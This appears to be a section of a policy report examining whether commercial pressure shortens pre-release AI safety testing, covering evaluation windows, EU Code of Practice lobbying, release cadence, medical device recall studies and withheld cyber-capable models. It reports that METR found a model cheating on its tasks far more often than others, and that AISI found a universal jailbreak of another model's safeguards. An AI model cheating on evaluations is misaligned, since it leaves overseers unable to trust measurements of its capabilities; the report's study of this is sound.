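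Developers rarely explain why testing periods are so short. Anthropic said AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that longer access may delay a release and requires more company supervision, which fits the idea that delay is expensive. It also gives the technical reason that a model may change so much in its last 20 business days that evaluators test something different from the final product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that access is at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

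In one case, lack of time limited what outsiders could conclude. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and gave no formal assessment, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. This left buyers and authorities with one fewer independent opinion, though nobody knows whether a longer evaluation would have found a fault.

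The evaluation of GPT-5.5 also remained incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair, but AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full set of safety tests and feedback from nearly 200 early users, and calls the safeguards the company's strongest to date.

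In this case, a short test found a serious fault, but no second test confirmed the repair. Transformer does not attribute AISI's difficulty to a lack of time, so the case is not proof of commercial pressure. It does show that OpenAI could release the model without waiting for independent confirmation.

Some obstacles would remain even if testers had more time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. To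 narrow the range, it would need tasks that are harder to cheat on.

METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. It does praise OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of models and for sharing information about incidents. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a week with this kind of access may be more useful than a month with an ordinary account.

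### Lobbying over testing time

Companies have also tried to influence how much time the rules require for testing. In February 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, Microsoft sent the German government a paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The draft expected developers to give external evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers let selected assessors examine a model under strict security and confidentiality rules.

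Microsoft instead wanted the Code to recognise outside assessments after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). It also opposed a requirement to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on safety work, because it thought this could lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating tests.

The final Code kept most of the provisions on external evaluators that Microsoft had opposed, including adequate time for evaluation before release. However, it gives 20 business days only as an example of adequate time, and it allows exemptions. Microsoft later signed the Code.

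The paper shows that Microsoft wanted less outside testing before release, as one would expect if such testing is costly, but it does not show that Microsoft tests its own products poorly. According to the passage miclchen quotes, more than 70 experts from its red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so not an independent evaluator. Microsoft's argument for assessments after release has some merit, because thousands of outsiders can find weaknesses that a small team would miss, but by then the public is already using the model.

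### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google has signed the Code of Practice, so its release pace can be compared with the Code's 20 business days.

Evaluating the four models one after another, for four weeks each, would have taken Google sixteen weeks, but a company can evaluate several models at once. With releases spread evenly over the seven weeks, two teams working in parallel could have given every model its full four weeks. Google may also have started long before the first release.

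Some of the models may have needed no external evaluation, because the exemption for similarly safe models could apply to a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. The exemption would be harder to claim for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index. The higher score does not rule it out, though, because the index measures general ability and the exemption depends on particular risks.

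The release dates therefore do not show that Google tested too little. In outside tests by Gray Swan, the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. To find out whether each model was evaluated adequately, the AI Office would have to check the start and end dates in Google's records.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Studying all products of one kind avoids the bias of individual cases, which attract attention because something went wrong. Medical devices suit this approach because American authorities keep public records of approvals and recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Nearly all were cleared through a procedure that does not require a company to test a new device prospectively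 on people.

Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that went through the same procedure. Many of the devices were new, so there had been less time for late recalls to occur. The study's survival figures allow for this and still show an early peak, with about 3.4% of devices first recalled in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two.

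Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% from established listed companies and 97% from smaller listed ones.

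Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch faster, but they did not measure this pressure and call for further research. Sales are another possible explanation. If two scanners each make a serious error once in 100,000 scans, one that performs a million scans a year will make about ten errors a year, while one that performs 1,000 will probably make none for decades. If listed companies sell more devices, their faults will be found more often even if they test just as well. The analysis accounted for validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not sales. A company that monitors its products carefully may also issue more recalls.

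The link between missing validation and recalls is weaker in a later study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices and found 43 with a recall, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices without information on clinical studies had a recall rate about 1.4 times as high as devices with published studies. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the earlier study.

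The studies make it plausible that clinical testing would have caught some of these faults before sale, particularly frequent diagnostic errors, but they cannot show how many. A company may have run tests that the public summary doesn't mention, and a trial with 300 patients would usually miss an error that affects one patient in 10,000.

American rules set target dates for the FDA to decide on most drug applications. These dates do not depend on how safe a drug is, so research on them comes closer to isolating time pressure than comparisons between listed and private companies do. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. The drugs it decided on at the last minute may also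 have been the more difficult cases, and the pressure was on the regulator, not the manufacturer.

### Companies that held back

Some companies have delayed or restricted a product they could have sold. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations for securing their software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. Transformer judged the two models similarly capable of cyberattacks, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly weaker. Two competitors in similar positions made opposite decisions, so competition alone did not determine their choices.

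Anthropic's decision may have had commercial advantages too. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, suggested that fear was an effective way to market such a model. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, at least partly supports Anthropic's concern. It found that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The restriction on this class of model was short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with additional safeguards.

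OpenAI made a similar decision in August, when it postponed the release of its Astra model because it was concerned that hackers could use it to overwhelm defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and another incident then would have been especially damaging to OpenAI. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by December.

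These decisions are good evidence against the claim that companies always give in to pressure. However, they all concern hacking, a danger that is easy to explain to the public and could also harm the companies. There is no comparable evidence that companies hold back products because of ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a triage system that misranks a few messages.

Caution can also reduce testing. After Anthropic disclosed security breaches of its own on 30 July, it said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. This lowered the risk that a test would harm outsiders, but while the halt lasts, the company has less evidence about what its models can do.
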